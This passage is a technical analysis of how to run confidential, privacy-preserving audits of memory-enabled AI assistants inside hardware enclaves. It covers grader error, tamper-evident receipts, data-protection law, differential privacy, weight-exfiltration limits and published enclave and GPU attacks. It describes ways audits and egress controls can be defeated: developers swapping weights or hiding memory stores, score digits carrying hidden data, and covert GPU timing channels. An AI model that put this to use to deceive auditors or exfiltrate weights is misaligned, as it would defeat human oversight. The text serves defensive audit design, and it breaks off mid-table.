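An answer that draws on memory may mention the user's divorce or illness. Trask and colleagues report that in Google's pilot, the auditor's staff decrypted and graded the outputs themselves. That was harmless because no answer reflected a real person's memory, but in the three-party test, 60,000 answers could reflect one. Asking users to grade their own answers would protect their memories but reveal the questions to them.

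That leaves grading by a model in the enclave, as in the auditor-in-a-box design, but the model's mistakes can distort the result. Suppose the true failure rate is p, the grader catches a share s of real failures, and it wrongly flags a share u of good answers. The rate it reports is

p′ = sp + u(1 − p) = u + (s − u)p.

If s and u are the same with and without memory, the reported effect is (s − u)Δ. For example, a grader with s = 0.90 and u = 0.05 would report 85% of the true effect, and the auditor can correct this error.

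The more serious error arises when the grader treats the two conditions differently. Suppose the true failure rate is 10% in both, so memory has no effect. If the grader misclassifies personal details as failures and u rises to 0.10 with memory, the measured failure rates are 18% with memory and 13.5% without. The audit would show an effect of 4.5 percentage points that doesn't exist.

The auditor should therefore measure s and u separately for each condition. People can grade answers from the rehearsal with invented users, and the auditor can compare their marks with the model's. A few volunteers might also let the auditor read some of their real answers, which would show whether the grader performs equally well on real memories. Omega's privilege levels could help keep the scoring instructions out of reach of the developer's inference code.

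### Releasing the summary and destroying the copy

Finally, the enclave releases the results that all parties approved, such as Δ and the two failure rates for the whole group. According to the ICO, an enclave protects personal information in its outputs only if its code includes specific steps to do so, such as adding noise.

The program has to start destroying user data before the audit ends, because the 300 users take turns on the same GPU. The GPU's memory holds intermediate values that, according to Forough and colleagues, can contain verbatim reconstructions of conversations. The program has to clear these values after each user, or one person's memory could affect another's answers. Restarting the enclave each time would be safer. Bodea and colleagues measured a startup time of about 18 seconds for one enclave, which adds up to an hour and a half for 300 users, plus the time to reload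 the weights. That would be reasonable for a small model but much less so for one with a trillion parameters.

When the audit ends, the enclave shuts down and loses its keys. Encrypted copies may remain on the host's disks, and attestation cannot prove that the host deleted them. If each user's copy is encrypted with its own key, used only for this audit, any leftover copy becomes unreadable once everyone who held the key has deleted it. The developer's original records are unaffected.

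### Matching the tested copy to the deployed assistant

The developer could supply altered weights, or a memory with awkward entries missing. The future work listed in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* includes checks against two similar tricks, swapping the audited model and deleting its logs.

One possible remedy would have the developer commit itself before anyone knows who will take part. With each ordinary answer, the serving system would send the user's app a signed receipt,

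R = (t, H(W), H(C), H(r ‖ root)),

where t is the time, H is a hash function, W now stands for the complete weights, C is the inference code, r is a random number that the app also receives, and root is a single hash that represents the whole user state. To compute the root, the system hashes every memory, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value remains. In a store of 1,024 memories, a user could confirm that a particular one is included by checking it against just ten other hashes. The random number is necessary because some memories are easy to guess. Without it, anyone who saw the receipt could hash likely memories until one matched.

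During the audit, the enclave would recompute these hashes from the material it receives and reject any user whose hashes don't match the last receipt before the copy. If the auditor chose the 300 people at random after the receipts existed, the developer would have to falsify receipts for a large share of its users to be confident of influencing the result.

Parts of this scheme already exist. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a memory store that identifies entries by their content and signs them. Opal combines hash-tree roots with a counter on the user's devices, and its enclave accepts a request only if the counter is exactly one higher than before. This stops the host from presenting an old version of the memory. Kaviani and colleagues note that the counter must stay out of the provider's storage, because the provider could otherwise replay an old counter along with the old memory.

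A receipt from an ordinary server doesn't prove which weights ran, because the developer could sign the hash of one set while running another. If the product ran in an enclave, attestation could cover the receipt, much as Schnabl and colleagues use enclaves to tie a public service to an audited model.

Even then, the hashes cannot prove that the user state is complete. If the assistant had a second store outside the hash tree, every hash would stay the same. This is a realistic concern because commercial assistants have stored more than they show their users. Hashes also can't show that a memory is true or, as Forough and colleagues point out, that nobody tampered with the weights during training. As an extra check, users could ask their ordinary assistant some harmless questions and have the enclave compare its answers with the test copy's. This might reveal that the test copy is a different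 model, but normal variation between answers would hide a small change.

### Does data-protection law still apply?

Using an enclave does not exempt anyone from the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, according to Sweden's data-protection authority, IMY. Its *Trusted execution environments for connected vehicles* (2026) examines a case comparable to this test, in which Volvo plans to send video from its trucks to an enclave that a mobile network operator would provide. IMY treats the enclave as a security measure and considers that every stage, including the work inside it, will typically count as processing personal data, even if no person can read the data.

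The enclave may still change who is responsible. The GDPR distinguishes controllers, which decide why and how to process data, from processors, which act on their behalf. IMY says companies offering enclaves would usually be processors. But it saw reasons not to classify the network operator as one, because Volvo would keep control of the keys and the attestation checks, and the operator could do very little to protect the rights of the people filmed. IMY also says the controller must be able to show that the measures preventing the operator from accessing the data work in practice.

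By the same reasoning, an independent data centre might have few duties in the audit if it controlled neither the keys nor the attestation. A developer that hosted the test would have a much weaker case for limited duties, since it already decides how the assistant uses people's memories. The auditor would probably share responsibility even if it read none of the memories, because it chooses the purpose and the tests. However, IMY did not consider an audit, and the Volvo service is not yet in operation.

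Saved memories and emails also describe users' friends, colleagues and relatives, and the consent of the 300 users does not cover them. The developer and the auditor would probably need another legal basis for processing these people's data. Leaving linked mailboxes out of the test would reduce the problem but make the copy less faithful.

Germany's data-protection authorities warn in the DSK's *Confidential Cloud Computing* that users cannot always check whether a service is using confidential computing, because the application usually has to be specially built to pass the attestation on to them. The authorities also advise particular care when data move from storage into use and the encryption key changes. This happens in step 3 of the audit if the developer's ordinary servers decrypt the user state and re-encrypt it for the enclave, and the developer could then read or alter the decrypted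 copy. A store like Opal, which encrypts memory under a key derived from the user's own secret, could avoid this by letting the user release the key directly to the audit enclave.

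## What the released results can reveal

Even a perfect enclave reveals whatever its approved output contains. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) distinguishes input privacy, which protects secrets during a computation, from output privacy, which limits what people can work out from the results. Enclaves provide only input privacy. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* describes a workflow in which researchers receive the answers to approved questions and learn nothing else about the company's systems, but those answers alone can reveal a lot.

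### A size limit protects weights but not people

A model with a trillion one-byte parameters takes up 1 TB. Test code that filled a 10 kB report with stolen weights would get 10,000 of them, a hundred-millionth of the model. Developers can therefore protect weights by limiting egress, the information that leaves the enclave. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists rate limits, quotas and enforced formats as ways to do this, and reports that Anthropic limits egress. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI companies against hostile states, calls for a physical cap on the bandwidth leaving the isolated network zone that holds the weights. A physical cap would still work if attackers defeated the software.

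The cap has to be far below 1 TB, because a thief doesn't need an exact copy of the weights. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a small Qwen model to 1.15 bits per parameter, then trained it further to recover accuracy. Its accuracy on a general-knowledge test ended up only 1.6% lower than the original's. They estimate that attackers could compress 16-bit weights by a factor of 16 to 100. For weights stored at one byte each, the factor is 8 to 50, which would reduce 1 TB to between 20 and 125 GB. The evidence for the strongest compression is weaker, because it comes partly from measuring errors in a larger model's weights without testing how well that model still worked. Even at 20 GB, a thief would need two million reports of 10 kB each to extract the weights.

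The same report is more than large enough to hold the other two secrets. If the auditor's 200 questions average 300 characters, they take up 60 kB. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models can compress ordinary text to about a tenth of its size, so all 200 would fit in about 6 kB. A damaging fact about a user, such as whether they have told their assistant about a pregnancy, takes a single bit, so any report large enough to be useful could leak it.

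### Why volume is a crude guide

Some audits need more than a short report. Suppose an auditor records the raw activations from 60 layers, each with 16,384 two-byte numbers. That is 60 × 16,384 × 2 bytes, or about 2 MB, per token. The recordings would pass 1 TB after roughly 510,000 tokens. The hypothetical audit's 120,000 responses would reach that total by the fifth token of each answer.

Crossing that line would not give the auditor the weights, because activations are repetitive and also depend on the prompts. Staying below it can still expose them, however. For a layer with 16,384 inputs and 16,384 outputs, recordings of 16,384 sufficiently varied tokens, about 1 GB, would be enough to solve for nearly all of its 268 million weights, apart from rounding errors. An egress filter, such as the one in the glass-box design, therefore has to check which values leave as well as how many.

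Attacks on commercial models show how much structure ordinary outputs can carry. A language model's last step is

z = Wh,

where h is a list of d internal numbers, W is the output layer's weight matrix, and z contains one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than d, so the possible lists z occupy only a d-dimensional part of the space available to them. An attacker who collects more than d of these lists can count the independent directions to find d, and can use the same directions to reconstruct W up to a change of coordinates. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), researchers recovered this layer from OpenAI production models in 2024 for less than $20. They relied on the probabilities that the service reported and on a setting that biases the model towards or against chosen tokens. Providers have since restricted both. Another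 proposed defence, in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026), is to disturb the logits slightly, but an auditor who needed exact probabilities would then get inexact ones.

Even with the probabilities hidden, an attacker can recover logits if the bias setting remains. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) recovered two exact logits from the model's choice of token alone, in at most 52 queries. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, and the gap between neighbouring values doubles at each power of two, so the winner of a near tie depends on how large the logits are. An attacker can choose biases that create such ties. Chen and Gong used this to extract the 512 × 64 output layer of a small model, again up to a change of coordinates. The attack needs a model that always picks the highest-scoring token and computes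 the same scores each time. In their tests, subtracting the largest logit before adding the biases stopped the leak. An audit enclave could leave out the bias setting unless a test needed it.

Limits on the number of queries also help. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated d for 32 open models with an average error of 23%, using only the probability of each token the model produced. Adding response times made it possible to roughly estimate the number of layers and parameters. But the method needs more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters. If answers in the hypothetical audit averaged 500 tokens, the whole audit would produce 60 million tokens, less than 0.03% of that.

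Neither defence stops an ordinary test score from revealing a trade secret such as a model's parameter count. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 questions about obscure facts, which a model can answer only if its weights store those facts. Larger models store more, so the share of correct answers predicts the number of parameters, even though a score out of 1,400 contains less than 11 bits. In a leave-one-out test on 93 open models, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the true number. Anyone can put these questions to a public chatbot, so an audit would add to the exposure mainly when the model is unreleased.

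Ten yes/no answers are enough to expose a person, but they are a poor way to steal a model's abilities. Rinberg and colleagues let the smaller Haiku 4.5 ask Claude Opus 4.5 ten yes/no questions about problems that Haiku had failed and a larger model had solved. On easier benchmarks, Haiku then solved 23 to 72% of them, but most of this gain probably did not come from Opus. On school mathematics problems, Haiku recovered 23% with Opus answering and 19% when it answered its own questions. On algebra, Opus's answers made no clear difference.

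### Reading memories out of a model's internals

Activations can reveal the prompt even when they reveal little about the weights. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, different prompts almost always produce different activations, and uses this to recover the exact text. The activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point, so someone who can run the model can try possible first tokens until the activations match, then keep that token and do the same for the next.

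The user's memory and the auditor's question are in the same prompt, so a full recording of activations covers both. Recovering the prompt from that recording requires the weights, which the developer has but the auditor lacks. If the auditor shared its recordings to support a finding, the developer could read the secret questions and the user's memories from them. An audit of internals that uses real memories should therefore do its calculations inside the enclave and release only a summary.

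Releasing probabilities poses a weaker version of the same risk. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could infer many attributes of a model's input from its 20 highest logits, the number that several commercial services expose. The classifiers did better than chance after training on as few as 100 examples. Releasing probabilities with an answer might therefore disclose something about the user that the answer doesn't mention.

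### How differential privacy hides one person

Averages look safer than individual answers, but exact averages can still give someone away. Suppose the audit reports that memory raises the failure rate by 4.0 percentage points across 300 users. One user then withdraws, and a second report gives 3.8 points for the remaining 299. Anyone can calculate the missing person's result:

300 × 0.040 − 299 × 0.038 = 0.638.

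Memory raised that user's failure rate by about 64 points. A minimum group size, like the one in *Auditor in a box*, would not prevent this because both groups are large.

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a published result would have been almost as likely if any one person's data had been different. Let A be the procedure that produces the result, and let D and D′ be two sets of user data that differ in one person. A satisfies the guarantee at level ε if, for every set S of possible results,

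Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. At ε = 1, one person's data can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. Suppose someone knows everything about the other 299 users and thinks there is a 50% chance that the last one has a certain illness. The published result could raise that estimate to at most about 73%.

The usual way to achieve this is to add random noise. For user i, let dᵢ be the effect of memory on the failure rate, which must lie between −1 and 1. The audit's Δ is the mean of these 300 numbers. Replacing one user can change dᵢ by at most 2, and so can move the mean by at most 2/300, or 0.67 percentage points. The enclave then draws noise x from the Laplace distribution, whose density is

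p(x) = (1/2b) exp(−|x|/b), with b = (2/300)/ε.

If the true mean moves by 2/300, the probability of any given result changes by a factor of at most exp(ε), as the definition requires. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × b, or about 0.9 percentage points at ε = 1, and is smaller than 2 points in 95% of cases. An effect of five points would usually be clear, but the noise could easily hide an effect of one point. Chance differences between users add a similar amount of uncertainty. If their individual effects had a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 300 users would have a standard error of about 1.2 points before any noise is added.

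The same method is useless for a single user. The result can change by 2 instead of 2/300, so the noise has a standard deviation of 283 percentage points around an answer that must lie between −100 and 100. Better engineering can't fix this, because the guarantee is meant to hide what is true of any one person.

The hypothetical audit can halve the noise, to about 0.5 points, without weakening privacy. The answers generated without memory contain no user data, so the enclave can publish their failure rate exactly. Only the failure rate with memory needs noise, and because each user's rate lies between 0 and 1, one person can move the average by at most 1/300. This method doesn't work if the questions are tailored to each user, because the answers without memory then contain personal information too.

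*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a Google system that already combines enclaves with differential privacy. A language model in the enclave sorts transcripts from users who have opted in, and the system releases only noisy totals, with ε = 1 in the published example. The privacy guarantee applies to the totals whatever the model is asked, even if the question is meant to single out one person. This would be valuable in an audit with secret questions, because users could know that their privacy was protected in the published average without inspecting the questions.

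The choice of ε remains a judgement about acceptable risk. NIST, the US standards agency, calls differential privacy relatively mature but says that a lack of standards makes it harder to use well. Its guidelines, by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), are meant to help organisations assess vendors' claims. In practice, the noise must come from a source inside the enclave that the host cannot predict, or the host could subtract it. *An Algorithmic Framework For Differentially Private Data Analysis on Trusted Processors* (2018) points out that if the host can watch memory access patterns, the guarantee must cover them as well as the output.

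### Repeated questions and privacy budgets

Noise protects users less each time someone asks about them. If the enclave answered the same question 100 times with fresh noise, the auditor could average the answers and cut the noise from 0.9 points to 0.09. Differential privacy accounts for this by adding up the losses: releases at levels ε₁, ε₂ and so on have a combined level of at most

ε = ε₁ + ε₂ + …

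A privacy budget limits how much the released results can reveal about a user in total. Once the budget is used up, the enclave has to reject further questions about that user.

Monthly audits use up a privacy budget quickly. Twelve reports on the same 300 people at ε = 1 add up to ε = 12, which guarantees almost no privacy because one person's data could make a result up to about 163,000 times as likely. Spreading a total of ε = 1 over the twelve reports would raise the noise in each to 11 percentage points. Recruiting 300 new users every month would be better, because each person would appear in only one report. The audit could then track the average effect over the year, but not how it changes in individual people.

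The budget has to be tracked per user rather than per auditor, because two auditors who each stayed within their own limits could still combine their results. It also needs a safeguard like Opal's counter, or the host could restore old records and make a spent budget look unused.

Egress limits for weights need the same kind of tracking, because reports that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. Thiergart and colleagues warn that current AI chips have no mechanism to stop someone from combining individually authorised operations to extract data. The developer should therefore cap the total amount of data released across all audits of a model.

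### Secrets hidden in scores

The discussion so far has assumed honest scores, but the auditor's test code or the developer's inference code could be malicious. Suppose the true effect is 4.1 percentage points and the report gives 4.1072919. Malicious code could use the extra digits to encode part of a user's memory. A standard 64-bit number has room for eight letters. Rounding to a tenth of a point leaves 2,001 possible values between −100.0 and 100.0, or just under 11 bits. That is too little to reveal much about the weights, but malicious code could still use it to tell a developer which of 2,000 topics the secret questions cover.

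For user data, the enclave should add the noise in a separate program that neither party can change. This protection still fails if one user's data can influence another's score. For example, malicious code could search the first user's memory for a diagnosis and mark every later answer as a failure if it finds one. The average would then change by far more than the 2/300 that the noise was meant to hide. To prevent this, the enclave has to process each user in isolation and limit each score to the agreed range before combining them. Clearing the GPU's memory between users is therefore necessary for the privacy of the results as well as their accuracy.

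Free text is much harder to control. A model in the enclave could rewrite failed answers to remove names and other personal details, but an unusual combination of job, illness and family situation can still identify someone. Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* describes such filtering as a heuristic whose protection is hard to state formally and may weaken as models change.

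### Which findings need a user's permission

| Audit question | What leaves the enclave | Can it stay private? |
|---|---|---|
| Does memory raise the average failure rate? | One noisy average for 300 users | Yes, if the effect is at least a few percentage points |
| Is the effect larger in one half of the group? | Two noisy averages for 150 users each | Only if the difference is large, because its noise is about 2.7 points |
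| Does the effect grow over a year? | One noisy average a month | Yes, with new users each month |
| Does memory cause rare but dangerous failures? | Evidence about a few people | No, it needs their permission |
| Is one person's assistant safe? | A result about that person | Only if nobody else receives it |
| What does a failure look like? | The text of an answer | No, unless an invented user can reproduce it |

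The most serious gap for a safety audit is that the released average can hide rare failures. If memory led an assistant to fail every question for one user and had no effect on the other 299, the average failure rate would rise by at most 0.33 percentage points, well within the noise. Adding users would not help, because one person's share of the average shrinks as fast as the noise does.

The enclave could instead encrypt the failed answer so that only the affected user can read it, and let that person decide whether to show the auditor. This would require consent separate from permission to take part in the test. The enclave should request that consent without the auditor learning whom it asked, since a refusal would otherwise reveal that the person's assistant had failed. Because the answer might reveal the question, the auditor would have to be willing to retire that question.

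## Laboratory attacks on enclaves

Limits on what leaves an enclave achieve little if someone can break into it. Since 2024, researchers have defeated enclaves without any chip maker's help, some by attaching cheap devices to the memory and others by using only software. These results contradict Trask and colleagues, who argue that a break-in would require the host and the chip maker to collude, because the hardware encrypts memory with keys that no software can read. They also argue that a cloud company could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory.

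Laboratory experiments can show that an attack is possible, but not how often it happens in practice. Researchers usually own the machine they attack, choose its software and can retry after a failure. Miller describes recent break-ins at commercial enclave services that exploited software flaws and careless configuration rather than attacks like these. But the lack of known cases outside the laboratory is weak reassurance, because some of these attacks would be hard to detect. KU Leuven (2025), the Belgian university where one of them was developed, says that the attack leaves no trace.

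### Tapping the memory

A server's main memory sits on removable modules, and the CPU encrypts everything an enclave stores there. In simplified form, it encrypts a 16-byte block P at address a as

C = Eₖ(P ⊕ Tₐ) ⊕ Tₐ,

where Eₖ is encryption under the key k and Tₐ is a mask that depends on the address. The formula contains no counter, so the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext. This property is called deterministic encryption. The link between the CPU and a confidential GPU avoids it by using a new counter value for every message.

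Intel accepted this weakness so that its enclaves could protect more memory. Its older enclaves, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), protect part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *Poster*, a summary of their TEE.fail attack, that SGX on personal computers did not use deterministic encryption but could protect only 512 MB of memory. The server version protects up to 1 TB.

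Repeated ciphertext can reveal a signing key. To sign an attestation report, software in the enclave multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by a secret number. To save time, it first fills a table with small multiples of the point, then looks up one entry for every few bits of the number. If each lookup covers four bits, the table has 16 entries. Someone recording the encrypted traffic can note the 16 ciphertexts as the table fills, then match the ciphertext from each lookup to one of them. Each match reveals four bits, so 64 matches reveal a 256-bit number.

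This method works poorly on weights or conversations, because a 16-byte block of either has far too many possible values to list. An attacker would do better to steal the attestation key and use it to obtain everything else.

Researchers have published four main attacks on the memory modules:

| Attack | Equipment | Target | Result | Response and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, 2024 | $10 | AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory through duplicate addresses | AMD added defences against some forms |
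| Battering RAM, 2025 | $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | The same, after the machine has passed its startup checks | Intel calls it out of scope; an optional mode on newer chips helps |
| WireTap, 2025 | Up to $1,000 | Intel SGX | Attestation keys, from repeated ciphertext | Intel calls it out of scope |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Intel's attestation key; on AMD, a program's signing key | Intel and AMD call it out of scope; Intel cannot fix it with an update |

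BadRAM and Battering RAM both make the processor misidentify where data are stored. BadRAM alters the chip that records a memory module's size, so that the module appears to have twice its real capacity. Two addresses then lead to the same place, and the host can reach protected data through the unprotected address. SecurityWeek reports that the equipment for BadRAM cost $10. Processors can check for duplicate addresses at startup, but Battering RAM uses a small circuit board between the CPU and the memory, called an interposer, to create the duplicates after that check.

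WireTap and TEE.fail observe memory traffic without altering it. According to Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure*, WireTap's main contribution is its low cost, since experts already knew about the weakness in SGX. TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier work had estimated that such equipment cost about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron.

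TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel. Intel's servers need at least eight memory modules to run these enclaves, but the equipment can monitor only one channel, so the researchers changed the kernel to steer the target data onto that channel. A host that controls both the building and the software could do this, unlike someone with only physical access. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes.

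### What a stolen attestation key does

Chuang and colleagues took Intel's key from a machine with the status "UpToDate", the best that Intel's verification gives. With that key, an attacker can sign any TDX or SGX report for unprotected software running outside an enclave.

In the hypothetical audit of 300 users, a dishonest host with a stolen key could forge and sign a report containing every value the auditor expects, the auditor's nonce, and the host's own public key. The report would pass every CPU check. The auditor would then encrypt its 200 questions to the host's key, and the users and the developer would release their secrets in the same way.

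The GPU check also fails, even though nobody has stolen a key from NVIDIA. Chuang and colleagues ran a workload without protection and presented a genuine GPU report from another computer as their own. Outsiders rely on the CPU's measurement to link the CPU and GPU reports, so if an attacker can forge that measurement, a genuine GPU report proves only that a protected GPU exists somewhere.

Unless the verifier requires particular processors, the stolen key can come from any machine it accepts, including one the attacker bought for the purpose. Even a careful inspection of the server used in the audit would therefore miss this attack.

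### The chip makers' reply

Intel (2025) says that such attacks are outside the scope of its memory encryption. Against someone with physical access, the encryption offers limited confidentiality and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel has therefore not assigned WireTap or Battering RAM a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. For extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, it recommends an optional integrity mode, available on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. That mode detects altered data, so it offers little protection against a device that only reads memory traffic. AMD also considers TEE.fail out of scope.

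Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) observes that threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks. But NVIDIA aims to resist "basic physical attacks", such as a probe on the CPU's memory connection, so users of a confidential GPU can easily get a different impression. Protection against such a probe depends on the CPU enclave, whose makers do not promise it.

The exclusion is reasonable when a company rents machines from a cloud provider that has no interest in its data, but much less so when the host is the developer being audited. A large developer could have afforded the $170,000 equipment, so the low cost matters more for small hosting companies and individual employees. KU Leuven names data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance programmes as possible attackers.

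### Attacks from the host's software

A host can also attack an enclave without opening the machine. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Milan was the first generation with SEV-SNP.

AMD's design is meant to limit the damage when old firmware turns out to have a flaw. The chip starts from a root secret S₂₅₅ and computes a chain

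Sᵢ₋₁ = H(Sᵢ),

where H is a one-way hash function. Firmware at version i receives only a key derived from Sᵢ. Someone who breaks version 5 can calculate the secrets for versions 4 and below, but cannot work backwards to version 6. A verifier that insists on recent firmware should therefore be safe.

Shen and Qin got around this by recovering the root secret. A flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 let them run their own code on the security processor. They found that AMD had blocked software from reading the root secret but not from changing it. By changing it and observing how the derived keys changed, they could work out the original. With the root secret, an attacker can forge a valid report for any firmware version, so setting a minimum version does not help.

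AMD acknowledged the first step and published a security brief in May 2026. In April, it had said the second step required no action because the attack depends on the flaw AMD had already disclosed. The attack is still possible, however, because the faulty startup code is permanently built into the chips. Shen and Qin have also published their own code. They demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so the simplest defence is to refuse reports from Milan processors.

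Other flaws have better remedies. Shen and Qin describe RMPocalypse and Fabricked, in which the host interferes with SEV-SNP while the machine starts, and CacheWarp and StackWarp, which corrupt a virtual machine as it runs. AMD responded with updates that raise the version numbers in its attestation reports, so a verifier can refuse machines that lack the updates. BadAML is harder to detect because it injects code into the enclave's kernel through startup tables that the launch measurement does not cover, which leaves the hash unchanged.

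Software attacks can also exploit deterministic encryption, because the host could read the ciphertext on older AMD processors. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights this way. Shen and Qin cite CipherSteal, which stole the data users sent to neural networks. AMD's newest processors hide the ciphertext from host software, but TEE.fail still recovered a signing key from one of them because its equipment reads the ciphertext from the wires.

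Intel's TDX relies on a program called the TDX module to keep enclaves and the host apart. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes a flaw in certain versions that could leak the module's memory one bit at a time. The flaw involves speculative execution, in which a processor predicts its next steps and starts on them early. An attacker who rents another enclave on the same server could exploit it, so an audit could be exposed even if the host is honest. Intel has published an advisory, and verifiers can refuse the affected versions.

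Secret code may be at risk as well as data. *Lost in the Pages* (2025) examines how a malicious hypervisor can recover WebAssembly programs from an SEV-SNP enclave by watching their memory use. The attack assumes a standard open-source runtime without extra hardening. An auditor that sent its scoring code as WebAssembly could reveal what it was looking for, even if the code arrived encrypted.

### Reconstructing a conversation from page faults

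In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the software attack closest to a memory audit. They recovered both questions and answers from a language model running in a TDX enclave, without breaking any encryption.

In many models, most of the units called neurons output zero for any given token. The attack exploits software that saves work by skipping the weights attached to these inactive neurons. The weights it reads therefore depend on the text, and the host can see part of this pattern because it manages the enclave's memory in blocks called pages. If the host temporarily blocks a page, the enclave must stop and request the page when it needs it, which shows the host when the page is used.

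Jo and colleagues watched only 100 neurons. For each token, they learned whether each of these neurons was active, but not how strongly. A neuron that is active with probability p carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. If p is 0.1, this is about 0.47 bits, so 100 independent neurons would provide 47 bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes only about 17. Real neurons overlap in what they reveal, but the margin is large.

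To turn the patterns into text, the attacker runs a separate copy of the model and tries likely next tokens until one produces the observed pattern. The reconstructed text scored above 0.95 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the original and is 1 for a perfect match. The monitoring slowed the model by 3.7 to 7.2%, which a customer could easily mistake for normal variation.

The attacker needs the base model's weights, which the developer has in an audit. If the developer were also the host, it could use this method to read the auditor's questions and the users' memories. When Jo and colleagues added an adapter that the attacker did not know, the attack still worked with 400 monitored neurons. User-specific tuning would therefore be poor protection against a developer that knows the base model.

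Jo and colleagues attacked a model that ran entirely on a CPU using PowerInfer, software that skips inactive neurons. The host cannot watch the weights this way when they are in a confidential GPU's memory. On a CPU, an audit can avoid the leak by using software that reads every weight for every token, which is slower but worthwhile when the host is also the developer. Models that send each token to a few specialised sub-networks might leak similarly if part of the model stayed in CPU memory.

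### Attacks on GPUs

Nobody has yet published an attack that reads prompts or weights directly out of an H100 in confidential mode. The main independent analysis, by Gu and colleagues, found exposed labels and timing signals but no plaintext. In one of the routes they examined, the queues that hold instructions for the GPU's security processor were also unprotected. An attacker might redirect the processor to malicious instructions, although it may reject them because they lack a valid signature. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the labels and making transfer times less revealing.

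Confidential mode does make one older kind of attack much harder, because it encrypts the traffic between the CPU and the GPU. Gu and colleagues cite work from 2020 and 2021 in which researchers reconstructed models by tapping that traffic when it was unencrypted.

Recent Rowhammer attacks have targeted ordinary GPUs. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so rapidly that bits change in neighbouring rows. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first such errors on an NVIDIA GPU, an RTX A6000. The attack changed at most eight bits, but corrupting a model's weights this way cut its accuracy by up to 80%.

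A year later, the same laboratory showed that an attacker could steal data as well as damage them. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) changed bits in the tables that control which program may use which part of the GPU's memory. A program with no special privileges could then read the whole memory, including another program's language-model weights and encryption keys. It could also take over the host computer.

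That attack assumed error correction was off. Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies that rented out such GPUs with error correction off, which avoids a slowdown of up to 10%. NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice. Turning on error correction is still sensible, but *GPUThor* (2026) describes an attack designed for GPUs that have it on.

None of these attacks defeats confidential mode, which the A6000 lacks. The H100 uses a different kind of memory, HBM, for which Lin and colleagues knew of no demonstrated Rowhammer attack, but NVIDIA's notice suggests that its Hopper and Blackwell generations may be vulnerable. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell encrypts its memory traffic, which would probably turn a carefully aimed bit change into random damage, but this needs testing.

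Rowhammer requires the attacker to run a program on the same GPU. In an audit, one of the parties would have to supply that program, for example in the auditor's scoring code or the hidden part of the developer's inference code. Both sides should therefore keep unreviewed low-level GPU code out of the enclave, even code that cannot use the network.

### Watching from a neighbouring GPU

Another customer on the same server may learn something about a GPU's activity without sharing that GPU. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) spied on one GPU by timing a second GPU's reads of its own data in the server's main memory. These reads took about 80 nanoseconds longer when the first GPU wrote to many different pages of that memory.

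The length of the slowdown shows how long a model has been generating text. Across five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the ranking of estimated answer lengths had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ranking. Because refusals are often shorter than answers, Song and colleagues could also tell whether a model had refused a request. Their balanced accuracy, which gives refusals and answers equal weight, reached 95.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

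The main result of an audit of dangerous requests may be the number of refusals, which a neighbour could estimate before the enclave adds noise. If the neighbour also knew whose memory was loaded when, it could learn something about a single user.

The attack needs a model that constantly moves data from the GPU to main memory, and it failed on about a third of new runs. A production system that moved data in bursts leaked too little to exploit. Song and colleagues tested ordinary GPUs, not GPUs in confidential mode. However, encryption hides the content of the traffic but would not remove the delays caused by competition for memory.

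The same delays can carry a deliberate message. A program on one GPU can write heavily for a 1 and pause for a 0, while an accomplice on the other GPU measures the effect. Song and colleagues sent 20 bits per second with almost no errors. If this worked in confidential mode, malicious code in an audit could evade every limit on the enclave's output:

| Secret | Size | Time at 20 bits per second |
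|---|---|---|
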